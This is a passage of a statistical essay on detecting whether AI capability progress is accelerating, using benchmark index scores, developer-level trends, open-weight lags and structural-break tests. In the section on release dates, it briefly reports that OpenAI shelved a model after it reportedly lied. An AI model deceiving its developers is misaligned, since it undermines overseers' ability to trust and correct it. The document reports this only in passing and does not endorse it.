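An increase in releases raises the apparent slope only temporarily. If companies keep releasing 20 models a year, next year's best is again about 7.5 points above the trend, and the slope returns to normal. The slope stays inflated only if the number of releases keeps growing, and each doubling adds slightly less than the last. Going from 20 to 40 adds 1.2 points, and going from 40 to 80 adds 1.1. Even if releases doubled every year, a slope of 15 would look like only about 16.

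Epoch AI's table lists 23 releases in the first half of 2023 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Assuming the same 4-point scatter, the increase in releases would explain about one of the 36 points that the record gained over that period. The true effect may well be smaller, because several releases from one company often share the same underlying model and so are not independent draws.

### Why records break the rules of regression

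Models that set records violate ordinary regression's assumptions that data points scatter evenly above and below the line and that each point's error is independent of the others.

A record series can only rise. It includes every model that scores well above the trend but leaves out any model below it that doesn't beat the previous record, which removes much of the scatter below the line. The series can therefore rise even when capability isn't improving. With ten releases a year, a 4-point scatter and no progress, the expected record would be 6.2 points above the true level after one year, 7.5 after two and 8.2 after three.

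Whether a model sets a record also depends on earlier models' scores, so one lucky score can keep later models from setting records. Two models released in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6), did not set records because GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) and Claude Fable 5 (162.5) had already scored higher. If GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 had each scored two points lower, well within their 90% intervals, both July models would have set records.

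Some of that luck is measurement error. When several models are similar, the one with the highest score is likely to have been scored too high. Such scores should fall as the data improves. Gemini 3 Pro's record fell from 153.99 to 153.06 between two editions of the table, though this is only one case. There has been the least time to correct the newest records, so this bias could make the end of a series too steep.

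Small revisions can also change which models set records. GPT-5.1 fell 0.08 points short of a record in an earlier edition and 0.66 points short in the September one. Epoch AI has since changed how it estimates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Refitting a trend on a single edition is therefore safer than adding new scores to an old table.

All of this matters more when there are few records, and Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is fitted to 13. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI refits the trend on 500 resampled versions of the data, then adds an allowance for how far models scatter around the line. The resulting 90% interval for a new record in June 2026 is eight points wide, or about seven months of progress. This method handles errors in the scores well, but its allowance for scatter still treats the records as independent.

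### Release dates and internal dates

Most analyses place a model at its release date because that date is public, but it can still be ambiguous. For example, Epoch AI's table gives 25 January 2024 as the release date of a model it labels "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)".

Companies also have models for some time before releasing them. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. All three were still internal when METR described them in early November.

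If the delay between completion and release is always the same, a break shows up late but with the right slope. A changing delay distorts the slope itself:

apparent slope = true slope × (1 − change in delay per year)

If the delay before release shrinks by a third of a year, from six months to two, over one year, a true pace of 15 points a year looks like 20. If the delay grows from two months to six, the same pace looks like 10. A company's progress will therefore seem to speed up if it starts rushing its models out and slow down if it adds months of safety testing.

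Including internal models can remove this distortion if the analyst can get their scores. According to thezvi, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But the older models then need internal dates too. If an analyst dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, three months before release, the new models' scores land 3.75 points above the trend line, the same gap that a real doubling of the pace would produce after three months.

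Some models are never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September over safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as an expected major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which was released earlier in September. If progress at OpenAI sped up with GPT-6.1 Astra, public data cannot show it yet. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026) reports that OpenAI can use the model's base for further training, so the gains may still appear in a successor, whose score would then combine two rounds of improvement.

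Delays can also create a false break. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each 3.75 points better than the last. It releases the January model immediately, holds the April model until early July for safety work, and releases the July model two weeks later. The best public score stays flat for almost six months and then rises 7.5 points in two weeks. A line fitted to the July releases alone would show a pace of nearly 100 points a year.

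### One model, twelve scores

So far each model has had a single score, but a company can sell the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. These levels control how much the model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions that use more computing power on each answer, and Epoch AI lists them as separate models. On 23 April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. Pro versions account for five of the 13 reasoning records.

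A line through the records from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 rises 16.7 points a year if Pro versions are counted as separate models, and 14.2 points a year if they are left out. The Pro version's lead over the standard one grew from 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 to 3.0 for GPT-5.5, so part of the steeper slope comes from spending more on each answer. Whether this is progress depends on the question. A trend at any price suits someone who wants to know what AI can do at its best, while a trend at a fixed price would also show models getting cheaper, which a record series doesn't show.

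The software around the model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing. A program called a harness passes each game state to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game and controls what the model can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model keep notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

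| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model got the best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day. If two models released months apart had got these scores, the difference would have looked like a huge leap. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

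This confusion occurred when OpenAI's launch announcement cited the 99.9% and many outlets compared it with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a very large rise, and ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step change. But in log-odds, the gap between the two harnesses at maximum effort is 3.7, more than the 3.0 between the two models.

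OpenAI had already shown the effect on the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now reports both results.

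For a trend, testing every model with the same harness matters more than which harness is right, but this is hard to do across a whole index. Ho and colleagues note that the benchmark results they took from outside sources generally do not use the same software setup for every model. Keeping one harness forever does not solve the problem either. If each new generation of models relies more on access to its earlier reasoning, a harness that discards that reasoning will understate each generation by more than the last. The trend will look too flat for years, and when the testers switch to a better harness, the missing progress will appear at once as a level shift.

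## How narrow and broad acceleration appear in the data

Analysts cannot distinguish a narrow acceleration from a broad one using frontier scores alone. They also need scores from developers that are not in the lead.

### Five developers, one of them faster

Suppose five developers each have a best model that scores 150 points, and each gains 15 points a year. They release improvements continuously, and the scores have no measurement error. In the narrow case, one developer doubles its pace to 30 points a year and the other four stay at 15. In the broad case, all five double their pace.

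After six months, the frontier has risen 15 points to 165 in both cases, instead of the expected 7.5 points, so a test that uses only record-setting models could not tell the two cases apart. The median developer, which ranks third of the five by best score, has gained 7.5 points in the narrow case and 15 in the broad one. The gap between first place and the median is therefore 7.5 points in the narrow case and zero in the broad one.

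The median pace rises only when a majority of developers speed up. If two of the five double their pace, the third-ranked developer still gains 7.5 points in six months, the same as if only one had. The mean pace rises with each developer that speeds up, from 18 points a year with one fast developer to 21 with two and 30 with all five. But a single extreme developer can also raise the mean, so it helps to report both.

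Ho and colleagues instead define breadth as the share of models that accelerate, and use shares as low as 10% in an appendix. They detect acceleration somewhat sooner when it affects all models than when it affects only some. Their formula doesn't include who developed each model, so the accelerating models need not share a developer. In real data they often would, which makes them easier to find.

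Suppose instead that the developer that doubles its pace starts 5 points behind the other four, at 145. It closes the gap at 15 points a year, so it catches up after four months. Until then, the frontier rises at the old rate. After six months the frontier is 10 points up, only 2.5 more than expected. A chart of that developer's best scores would have shown the change from the first day.

### Patterns that look the same at first

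Several other events produce the same numbers for a while. The table extends the example to twelve months and gives the points gained since the start.

| What happens | Frontier, 6 months | Median developer, 6 months | Frontier, 12 months | Median developer, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| All five double their pace | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| One doubles its pace | 15 | 7.5 | 30 | 15 |
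| One doubles its pace from 5 points behind | 10 | 7.5 | 25 | 15 |
| One releases a single model 7.5 points above the trend in month six | 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| One jumps 7.5 points, then resumes its old pace | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| All five jump 7.5 points, then resume their old pace | 15 | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| One doubles its pace and the rest follow six months later | 15 | 7.5 | 30 | 22.5 |
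| Four start 5 points behind and catch up in six months | 7.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 20 |

Four of these rows are identical at six months, with the frontier up 15 points and the median up 7.5. Only the leading developer's later releases can distinguish them. If its lead comes from a single outlier, the developer won't release a better model until the ordinary trend catches up with that outlier.

GPT-4 is the clearest real outlier. Epoch AI found that it topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points, so the frontier had barely moved while other developers caught up.

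When followers catch up with the leader, it can look like a broad acceleration, because most developers are improving faster than before. But the frontier's slope doesn't change, and the followers slow down once they reach it. If they overtake the leader and keep improving at the faster pace, their acceleration is more than catch-up.

A narrow acceleration can still be visible in the data after it spreads. If the other four developers double their pace six months after the first, all five end up with a slope of 30 points a year, as in the broad case, but a gap of 7.5 points remains between the first and the rest. The gap closes only if the followers also catch up, for instance by copying the leader's method outright, and the median then briefly rises faster than the frontier.

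### What happens to open-weight models

Many of the followers are open-weight models. Their distance from the frontier is another measure of breadth, and analysts give it either in points or in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) defines the lag in months in a form that works on any index:

lag = *D* − *T*

*D* is the release date of an open model, and *T* is the earliest date a closed model scored at least as high.

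Suppose the example also includes a sixth developer, which publishes its weights and starts at 145, 5 points and four months behind the frontier. If one of the closed developers doubles its pace and the open developer doesn't, the gap in points starts growing immediately and reaches 12.5 after six months. The lag stays at four months for the first four months, because the open developer is still passing levels that the frontier reached before the break. It then grows by half a month every month, reaching five months at month six and eight months at month twelve.

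If every developer's rate of progress doubles, including the open developer's, the gap stays at 5 points but the lag falls from four months to two, because the frontier covers 5 points in half the time. A shrinking lag in months can therefore be a sign that the whole field has sped up, even if the open developer is not catching up.

The next table lists the signs of each pattern, assuming that the open developer takes part in broad changes but not narrow ones.

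| Pattern | Frontier slope | Median slope | Gap from first to median | Slopes by developer | Lead | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad acceleration | Rises | Rises | Steady | All rise | Changes hands as before | Same in points, shorter in months |
| Narrow, by a leader | Rises | Unchanged | Keeps growing | One rises | Stays with one developer | Grows in points, later in months |
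| Narrow, from behind | Rises only after the overtaking | Unchanged | Grows after the overtaking | One rises | One change, then stays | Grows after the overtaking |
| One outlier | Jumps, then flat | Unchanged | Jumps, then shrinks | One appears to rise | One model leads for unusually long | Jumps in points, then shrinks |
| Level shift for all | Jumps, then as before | Jumps, then as before | Steady | All jump | Changes hands as before | Same in points, dips in months |
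| Followers catching up | Unchanged | Rises, then as before | Shrinks | Followers' rise | More developers take turns | Shrinks if open models join in |
| Narrow, then spreading | Rises | Rises later | Grows, then steady or shrinking | Rise one after another | One developer, then several | Grows, then depends on who follows |

### A slope change for each developer

The most direct measure of breadth is a regression in which every developer *i* has its own line and its own change of slope at the breakpoint *T*:

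score = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ·*t* + *c*ᵢ·max(0, *t* − *T*) + error

The max term is zero before the break and counts the years since then, so *c*ᵢ is the number of points a year that developer *i* has added to its pace. In the narrow case one *c*ᵢ is 15 and the rest are 0, while in the broad case all five are 15. To test whether the changes differ, an analyst fits the model once with a separate *c*ᵢ for each developer and once with a single shared *c*, then compares the leftover squared errors (RSS):

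*F* = [(RSS_shared − RSS_separate) / (*n* − 1)] / [RSS_separate / (*N* − 3*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of developers and *N* is the number of models. A large *F* means the developers' slopes changed by different amounts.

How many models does this take? Anthropic's nine company records scatter by about 2 points around their own line. Suppose each of the five developers releases one model a quarter with that much scatter, the data include a year before the break, and the analyst already knows the break date. The standard errors, in points per year, are then:

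| Estimate | 6 months after the break | 12 months after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Slope change of one developer | 9.7 | 5.1 |
| Slope change shared by all five | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| One developer's change minus the average of the other four | 10.9 | 5.7 |

An estimate usually has to be at least twice its standard error to be taken seriously. A doubling adds 15 points a year, so pooling data from five developers would reveal a broad acceleration within six months. By then, a narrow acceleration, confined to one developer, would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero in that developer's own data. Showing that one developer had sped up more than the others would take closer to a year. So we may know that progress has accelerated well before we know how many developers were involved.

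These figures are optimistic. They assume that errors are independent across developers, but a new benchmark can move everyone's scores together. They also assume that each developer releases a better model every quarter, which few do. With only two or three models on each side of the break, a developer's separate slopes are barely usable. METR uses a simple version of this approach, with separate estimates for Anthropic and for all developers together.

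### The middle and the top of the field

Quantile regression drops the developers' names and fits lines at chosen heights in the distribution of models. A line for the quantile τ minimises the sum of

ρ_τ(*u*) = *u* × (τ − 1 if *u* < 0, otherwise τ)

where *u* is the distance of a model's score above the line. At τ = 0.5, misses above and below cost the same, so half the models end up on each side. At τ = 0.9, a model above the line costs nine times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the line up until only a tenth of the models lie above. The analyst adds the same max term as before and compares the slope changes at the two heights. If both rise equally, the acceleration is broad. If only the top line steepens, it is narrow.

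Quantile regression needs dozens of models on each side of the break, which makes it one of the few methods that suit public AI data. It can miss an acceleration in fewer than a tenth of the models, because those models can all sit above the τ = 0.9 line without changing its slope.

Epoch AI's table allows a rough comparison without any fitting. From the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, the 90th percentile rose 18.4 points, about as much as the median and the best model, which is consistent with a broad advance. Over the following year it rose 12.1 points, more than the median but less than the best model, so the gap between the top and the middle widened. The changing mix of models could explain part of this, and only four of the 41 models from early 2026 lie above the 90th percentile.

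### Estimating the share that accelerated

A mixture model treats the releases after a break as a blend of two groups and estimates the share π that belongs to the fast one. If models scatter around their trend in a bell curve, the density of scores at a given time is

π × *N*(old trend + *c*·(*t* − *T*), σ²) + (1 − π) × *N*(old trend, σ²)

*N*(*m*, σ²) is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation σ. The fitting program alternates between calculating each model's probability of belonging to the fast group and re-estimating π and *c* with those probabilities as weights. In the five-developer example, the estimate of π should be 0.2 or 1 if each developer releases the same number of models.

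The method answers the question directly, but the two groups overlap heavily at first. Six months after the break, the fast models are on average 7.5 points above the slow ones. If the scatter is 4 points and the true share of fast models, π, is 0.2, a model exactly on the fast line has a 59% chance of belonging to the fast group. A worse problem is that the data already mix large and small models, so the method may separate flagships from mini versions instead of separating models by rate of progress. Using only each developer's best models avoids this, but leaves too few data points to estimate π.

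Fitting separate lines to groups of models is much easier when the groups are known in advance, as they were when Epoch AI did this for reasoning models and other models.

### Panel methods from economics

Economists often have the same kind of data, with many series over few periods. Jushan Bai's *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data* (2010) estimates one break date for all series at once. To apply it to slopes, an analyst would first convert each developer's scores into gains per quarter. A change of slope then becomes a change in the average gain. For every possible date *T*, the method computes

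*S*(*T*) = Σᵢ [Σ_before (gain − average gain before)² + Σ_after (gain − average gain after)²]

and picks the date with the smallest total. Each series has its own averages, so the changes may differ in size and some may be zero.

The method's great advantage is that it combines evidence across series. Bai showed that with enough series, a single period after the break can be sufficient to date it. In the broad case, the five squared slope changes add up to 5 × 15² = 1,125, compared with 225 in the narrow case. Including developers that didn't accelerate would add noise but no signal. The method therefore detects broad breaks well and narrow ones poorly, and it shows how broad a break is only if we also inspect the individual slope changes.

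There are too few AI developers, and they release models too irregularly, for this method to work well. Meta has no new score in the ECI table between April 2025 and April 2026. An analyst would have to fill those quarters with zeros or interpolated values, and either choice affects the estimated date of the break. Even for a developer that releases every quarter, a scatter of 2 points in the scores becomes a scatter of 2.8 points in the quarterly gains, while a doubled pace adds only 3.75 points a quarter.

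Stéphane Bonhomme and Elena Manresa's *Grouped Patterns of Heterogeneity in Panel Data* (2015) addresses breadth more directly. Their method sorts series into a few groups that share a path over time, without being told who belongs where. It chooses the group *g*(*i*) of each series and the path α of each group to minimise

Σᵢ Σ_t (*y*ᵢₜ − α_{g(i),t})²

Here *y*ᵢₜ would be developer *i*'s gain since the start. One group is enough if the acceleration is broad, but if it is narrow, the fast developer should form a second group by itself.

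Bonhomme and Manresa used the method to group dozens of countries by their paths to democracy. With ten AI developers there are 511 ways to form two groups, and the best of them will fit noticeably better than a single group even if the developers differ only by noise. A group with one member is just that developer's own trend line. For a handful of developers, separate regressions give the same information and are less prone to error.

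### The pace of ten developers

The ECI data are good enough for a first look at how broad any acceleration is. The table uses each developer's best score to date from the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table, and its last two columns give the pace in points per year.

| Developer | 30 Sept 2024 | 30 Sept 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | Pace to Sept 2025 | Pace since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 136.6 | 150.0 | 161.7 | 13.4 | 14.0 |
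| Anthropic | 130.0 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Google | 132.7 | 145.8 | 154.6 | 13.2 | 10.5 |
| Alibaba | 129.1 | 144.8 | 156.4 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek | 124.6 | 145.0 | 154.4 | 20.4 | 11.2 |
| Meta | 129.0 | 133.0 | 154.3 | 4.1 | 25.4 |
| Mistral | 127.5 | 135.3 | 142.5 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| xAI | – | 146.9 | 153.9 | – | 8.3 |
| Moonshot | – | 140.6 | 157.3 | – | 20.0 |
| Z.ai | – | 141.3 | 152.0 | – | 12.8 |

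These scores show no sign of a broad acceleration after September 2025. Among the seven developers with scores at all three dates, the median pace was 13.4 points a year in the first period and 13.9 in the second. Three of the seven slowed down. Meta sped up the most, but it started so far behind that its acceleration fits the pattern of a follower catching up.

A single release can greatly change a developer's row. DeepSeek released a much better model on 31 July 2026, and if the table had stopped a day earlier, DeepSeek's recent pace would have been 5 points a year instead of 11. Such accidents of timing partly cancel out across a dozen developers, which is a good reason to trust the median more than any single row.

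The gap between the leaders and the rest shows a slightly different pattern. The next table uses the same ten developers and edition, and counts Moonshot's Kimi K3 as open-weight, like earlier Kimi models.

| Date | Frontier | Median developer | Gap to median | Best open-weight model | Gap to open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sept 2025 | 150.0 | 144.9 | 5.1 | 145.0 | 5.0 |
| 31 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 146.3 | 8.8 | 146.5 | 8.6 |
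| 30 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 151.5 | 10.2 | 151.0 | 10.7 |
| 30 June 2026 | 162.5 | 152.3 | 10.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 Aug 2026 | 162.5 | 154.5 | 8.0 | 157.3 | 5.2 |

Both gaps roughly doubled in the seven months to April, so it was reasonable that spring to suspect a narrow acceleration at the top. Then the frontier barely moved for three months, Kimi K3 was released in July, and the gap to open-weight models returned to its earlier size. That looks more like uneven release timing, or an advance that others soon copied, than a lasting difference in pace.

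### Who holds the lead

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks. The article presents this as a sign of fiercer competition.

That count is of models, though, and a new leader often comes from the same developer as the model it replaces. The September edition also gives 17 changes, but only nine of them moved the lead from one developer to another. From the release of o1-mini in September 2024 to that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI held the lead on 596 of 635 days and Google on the other 39.

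OpenAI held the lead for almost two years, which matches the "narrow, by a leader" row in the table of signs, even though its pace was close to the median throughout. It started ahead and stayed there, helped by frequent releases. Turnover in the lead shows which developer is in front, and only a change in turnover is evidence that a developer's pace has changed.

Small revisions can alter even that evidence. In the July edition of Epoch AI's table, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, so OpenAI still led. In the September edition, Fable 5 led by 0.8 points. Anthropic's first lead since 2024 therefore appeared when Epoch AI updated the scores, three months after the model's release.

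### Three months behind, then four

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag of the best open-weight models was three months, or about 7 ECI points. It found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026.

In the worked example, the lag would have shortened if every developer had doubled its pace, so the increase in the lag is mild evidence against a broad acceleration that included open-weight developers. It is weaker evidence for a narrow acceleration among closed developers. A single release can move the lag by more than a month, and the two point estimates are hard to compare. Epoch AI described the earlier estimate of 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but those models are only 3 points apart in the September 2026 edition.

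Applying the lag formula to that edition gives longer and more variable lags:

- DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: one month
- Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: three months
- DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025: seven and a half months
- Kimi K2.6, April 2026: five months
- GLM-5.2, June 2026: seven months
- Kimi K3, July 2026: four and a half months

The lag rose during 2025 and has shown no clear direction since. Its size also depends heavily on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that GLM-5.2 lags by only 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because it matches GPT-5.4 on that index. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores more than 4 points below GPT-5.4.

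Lags can be even longer in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, and that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. If closed developers accelerated only in skills like these, a general index would understate the acceleration.

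The time it takes to match a famous model is another quantity, and it is a poor guide to the pace of the field when that model is an outlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. On the ECI, the first open model to match GPT-4 was Llama 3.1-405B, 16 months after GPT-4's release. By the lag formula, however, Llama 3.1-405B was only one month behind, because the closed frontier had hardly moved since GPT-4 and the first closed model to reach Llama's score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

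### Anthropic's climb from behind

Anthropic is the best candidate for a narrow acceleration in these data, and it closely resembles the example developer that started 5 points behind. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Anthropic's best model was 5.6 points below it. By June 2026, Anthropic was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI. Over those ten months, Anthropic gained about 21.5 points a year, roughly 1.5 times OpenAI's 14.

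It is less certain how much of this was a change in Anthropic's own pace. Lines through its company records rise by 8 points a year before October 2025, the date METR used, and by 18.5 points a year afterward, a ratio of 2.2. The earlier line starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Adding one older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raises the earlier slope to 12 and cuts the ratio to 1.5. The same calculation for OpenAI gives slopes of 14 and 20, a ratio of 1.4, partly because a list of records leaves out the months after April 2026, when OpenAI set no new record.

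A developer that was only catching up should slow down once it reaches the leader's level, while one that has accelerated should move ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on Epoch AI's index by November, 11.5 points above Fable 5. That is a rate of more than 20 points a year, which favours acceleration, but Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release publicly, may be an earlier sign of acceleration. To call the acceleration narrow, we would also need to know whether the other developers kept to their old pace after August.

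## Testing for a break when its date is unknown

The regressions in the previous section took the break date as given. In practice, analysts usually choose the date by looking at the same scores they then use to test for a break. An ordinary significance test therefore gives too many false positives, and the excess can be large when a series contains only 10 to 25 record models.

### A date chosen in advance

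The table gives the scores of twelve invented record models, released a fifth of a year apart. Every score lies within two points of a steady trend of 15 points a year, so the series contains no break.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 130 | 134 | 135 | 140 | 143 | 146 | 148 | 149 | 153 | 158 | 160 | 165 |

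Suppose an analyst has an outside reason to suspect a change between models 6 and 7, such as a new training method that appeared that month. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, compares one line through all *N* models with two separate lines, one on each side of the date:

*F* = [(RSS_one − RSS_two) / 2] / [RSS_two / (*N* − 4)]

RSS is again the sum of squared errors from a fit. The 2 is the number of extra parameters, a second intercept and a second slope, and *N* − 4 is the number of models minus the four parameters of the two lines.

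A single line through the twelve scores rises 15.1 points a year and leaves an RSS of 14.16. Two lines leave 8.17, so *F* = (5.99 / 2) / (8.17 / 8) = 2.93. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of an *F* at least this large without a break is

*p* = (1 + 2*F* / (*N* − 4))^(−(*N* − 4)/2)

which comes to 11% here. The usual 5% threshold corresponds to an *F* of 4.46, so the analyst has no good reason to believe in a break at that date.

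### What the search does to the test

Now suppose the analyst has no date in mind and tries every one that leaves at least three models on each side.

| Last model before the break | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 6.36 | 1.86 | 1.97 |

The best-fitting break date falls between models 7 and 8, where the estimated slope rises from 15.4 to 19.5 points a year. The break has an *F* of 6.36, which gives a *p* of 2.2% in the formula above. An analyst who relied on that *p* would report a 27% acceleration, even though the series has no acceleration.

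The formula gives the right probability for a date picked beforehand. Testing seven dates makes a large *F* more likely to occur by chance. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold in 30% of series without a break. The actual figure is lower because tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, but it is still above 5%.

The remedy is to compare the largest *F* with the largest *F* that a search would find in a series without a break. The manual of the statistics program Stata traces this idea to Richard Quandt in 1960. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the theory for a wide class of models. The result is the Quandt-Andrews or supremum test, and its statistic is simply

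sup-*F* = the maximum of *F*(*T*) over all candidate dates *T*

A crude correction that needs no theory is to multiply the smallest *p* by the number of dates. This gives an upper limit on the corrected *p*, here 7 × 2.2% = 16%. The exact value lies between 2% and 16%.

According to the Stata manual, supremum tests, which use only the maximum *F*, are much less able to detect real breaks than tests that average *F* over all the dates, and averaging works best when the change is small. But an average does not identify a break date.

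### Simulating the threshold

Published tables of critical values for the supremum test do not apply to a line fitted against time. Bai and Perron state in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (working paper 1995, published 1998) that one of their test's assumptions excludes variables with a trend. Under that assumption, information builds up evenly, so half the series provides half of it. But in the twelve-model series, the first six models provide only 12% as much information about the slope as all twelve, because a short stretch of time barely constrains a slope. This changes how strongly the *F* values at different dates are correlated, and so how large their maximum tends to be.

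Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, extended the theory to series with a trend. For a short series it is simpler to simulate the threshold. Bruce Hansen's *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models* introduced a bootstrap that keeps the explanatory variables fixed at their real values and allows them to include trends. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend bootstrapping the critical values in every case, even where tables exist. For record models the procedure is as follows:

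1. Fit one line to the real scores and keep the errors.
2. Flip the sign of each error at random and add the errors back to the line, which gives an artificial series without a break.
3. Run the whole search on that series and note its largest *F*.
4. Repeat 400 or 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of artificial series whose largest *F* is at least as large as the real one.

An easy mistake in the third step is to test each artificial series only at the date selected in the real data. The bootstrap then reproduces the uncorrected test.

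Flipping signs independently also assumes that the errors are independent, but those of record models are not. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) shows the effect of such dependence in temperature data, where a warm month tends to follow a warm month. Simulation raised the 5% threshold for a *t*-statistic from the usual 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6. To preserve the dependence, the paper kept the random signs constant within blocks of ten months. Twelve models are too few to do this well, since blocks of three would allow only 16 combinations of signs.

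Some shocks to a trend may never fade. If one laboratory finds a better method and every later model uses it, the series stays higher from then on. A run of such shocks can look like a change of slope. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes a test by Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu for a change in a trend's level or slope. The test's threshold is nearly the same whether shocks fade or persist. But its guarantees hold for long series, and a dozen models are too few to tell the two kinds of shock apart.

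### Two lines or one bent line

In the best two-line fit to the invented series, the second line starts 2.5 points below the first. This drop improves the fit a lot, but it makes little sense because the frontier is a record and cannot fall. The alternative is segmented regression with a continuous join, which fits a single line whose slope changes by *c* at *T*, like each developer's line in the previous section.

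The best-fitting bend is at model 9, where the slope rises from 14.2 to 18.9 points a year. Its RSS is 9.68, compared with 14.16 for a straight line and 5.47 for the two separate lines. About half of the apparent evidence for a break therefore came from allowing the drop between the two lines.

In 2003 Vito Muggeo published a widely used way to find the bend without trying every date. The analyst guesses a date *T*₀ and fits a line with both a bend *c* and a jump *L* there. If the true line has no jump, a nonzero *L* means that the guess was wrong, and the two lines actually meet at

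*T*₁ = *T*₀ − *L*/*c*

The analyst repeats the fit at *T*₁ and continues until the jump disappears. The procedure returns a date, two slopes and a standard error for each. The standard error of the date is roughly that of the jump divided by *c*. With six models on each side, ten weeks apart, and a scatter of 2 points, the jump has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the date has a standard error of about two months, and its 95% interval extends about four months either way. If the pace rises only to 20, the standard error is nearly six months and the interval extends about 11 months either way. If the pace does not change at all, the method fails, because *c* is close to zero and the estimated date can fall almost anywhere.

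A continuous join also cannot represent a real level shift. If one occurs halfway through the series, a bent line that accelerates before the jump fits exactly as well as one that slows down after it, and neither fits well. Two separate lines are safer if a jump is plausible, but they need one more parameter.

### Smooth curves

A break test can also reject a straight line correctly and still give a misleading date. Vera-Valdés examines a dispute over whether global warming has accelerated. One group found no detectable acceleration in data up to 2023, while another found it with over 98% confidence after adding 2024. Vera-Valdés proves that if warming speeds up continuously, a break test with enough data will reject a constant trend and return a break date, even though there was no abrupt change on that date. The same would apply to an AI trend that bends gradually as companies adopt a method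 one after another.

Testing directly for curvature avoids the search for a break date. The analyst adds a term such as *t*² or *t*·ln(*t*) to the line and checks whether its coefficient is positive. On the invented series, the *t*² term has a *t*-statistic of about 1.0, below the 2.3 needed, so the test correctly finds no curvature. The shape of the curve matters little for detection. In the temperature data, the two terms had a correlation of 0.97 after removing the linear trend. But when Vera-Valdés also estimated the shape from the data, the standard error of the curvature became several times larger. A dozen or two AI models may therefore be enough to show that a trend curves upward, but not to show how it curves or whether its slope changes abruptly.

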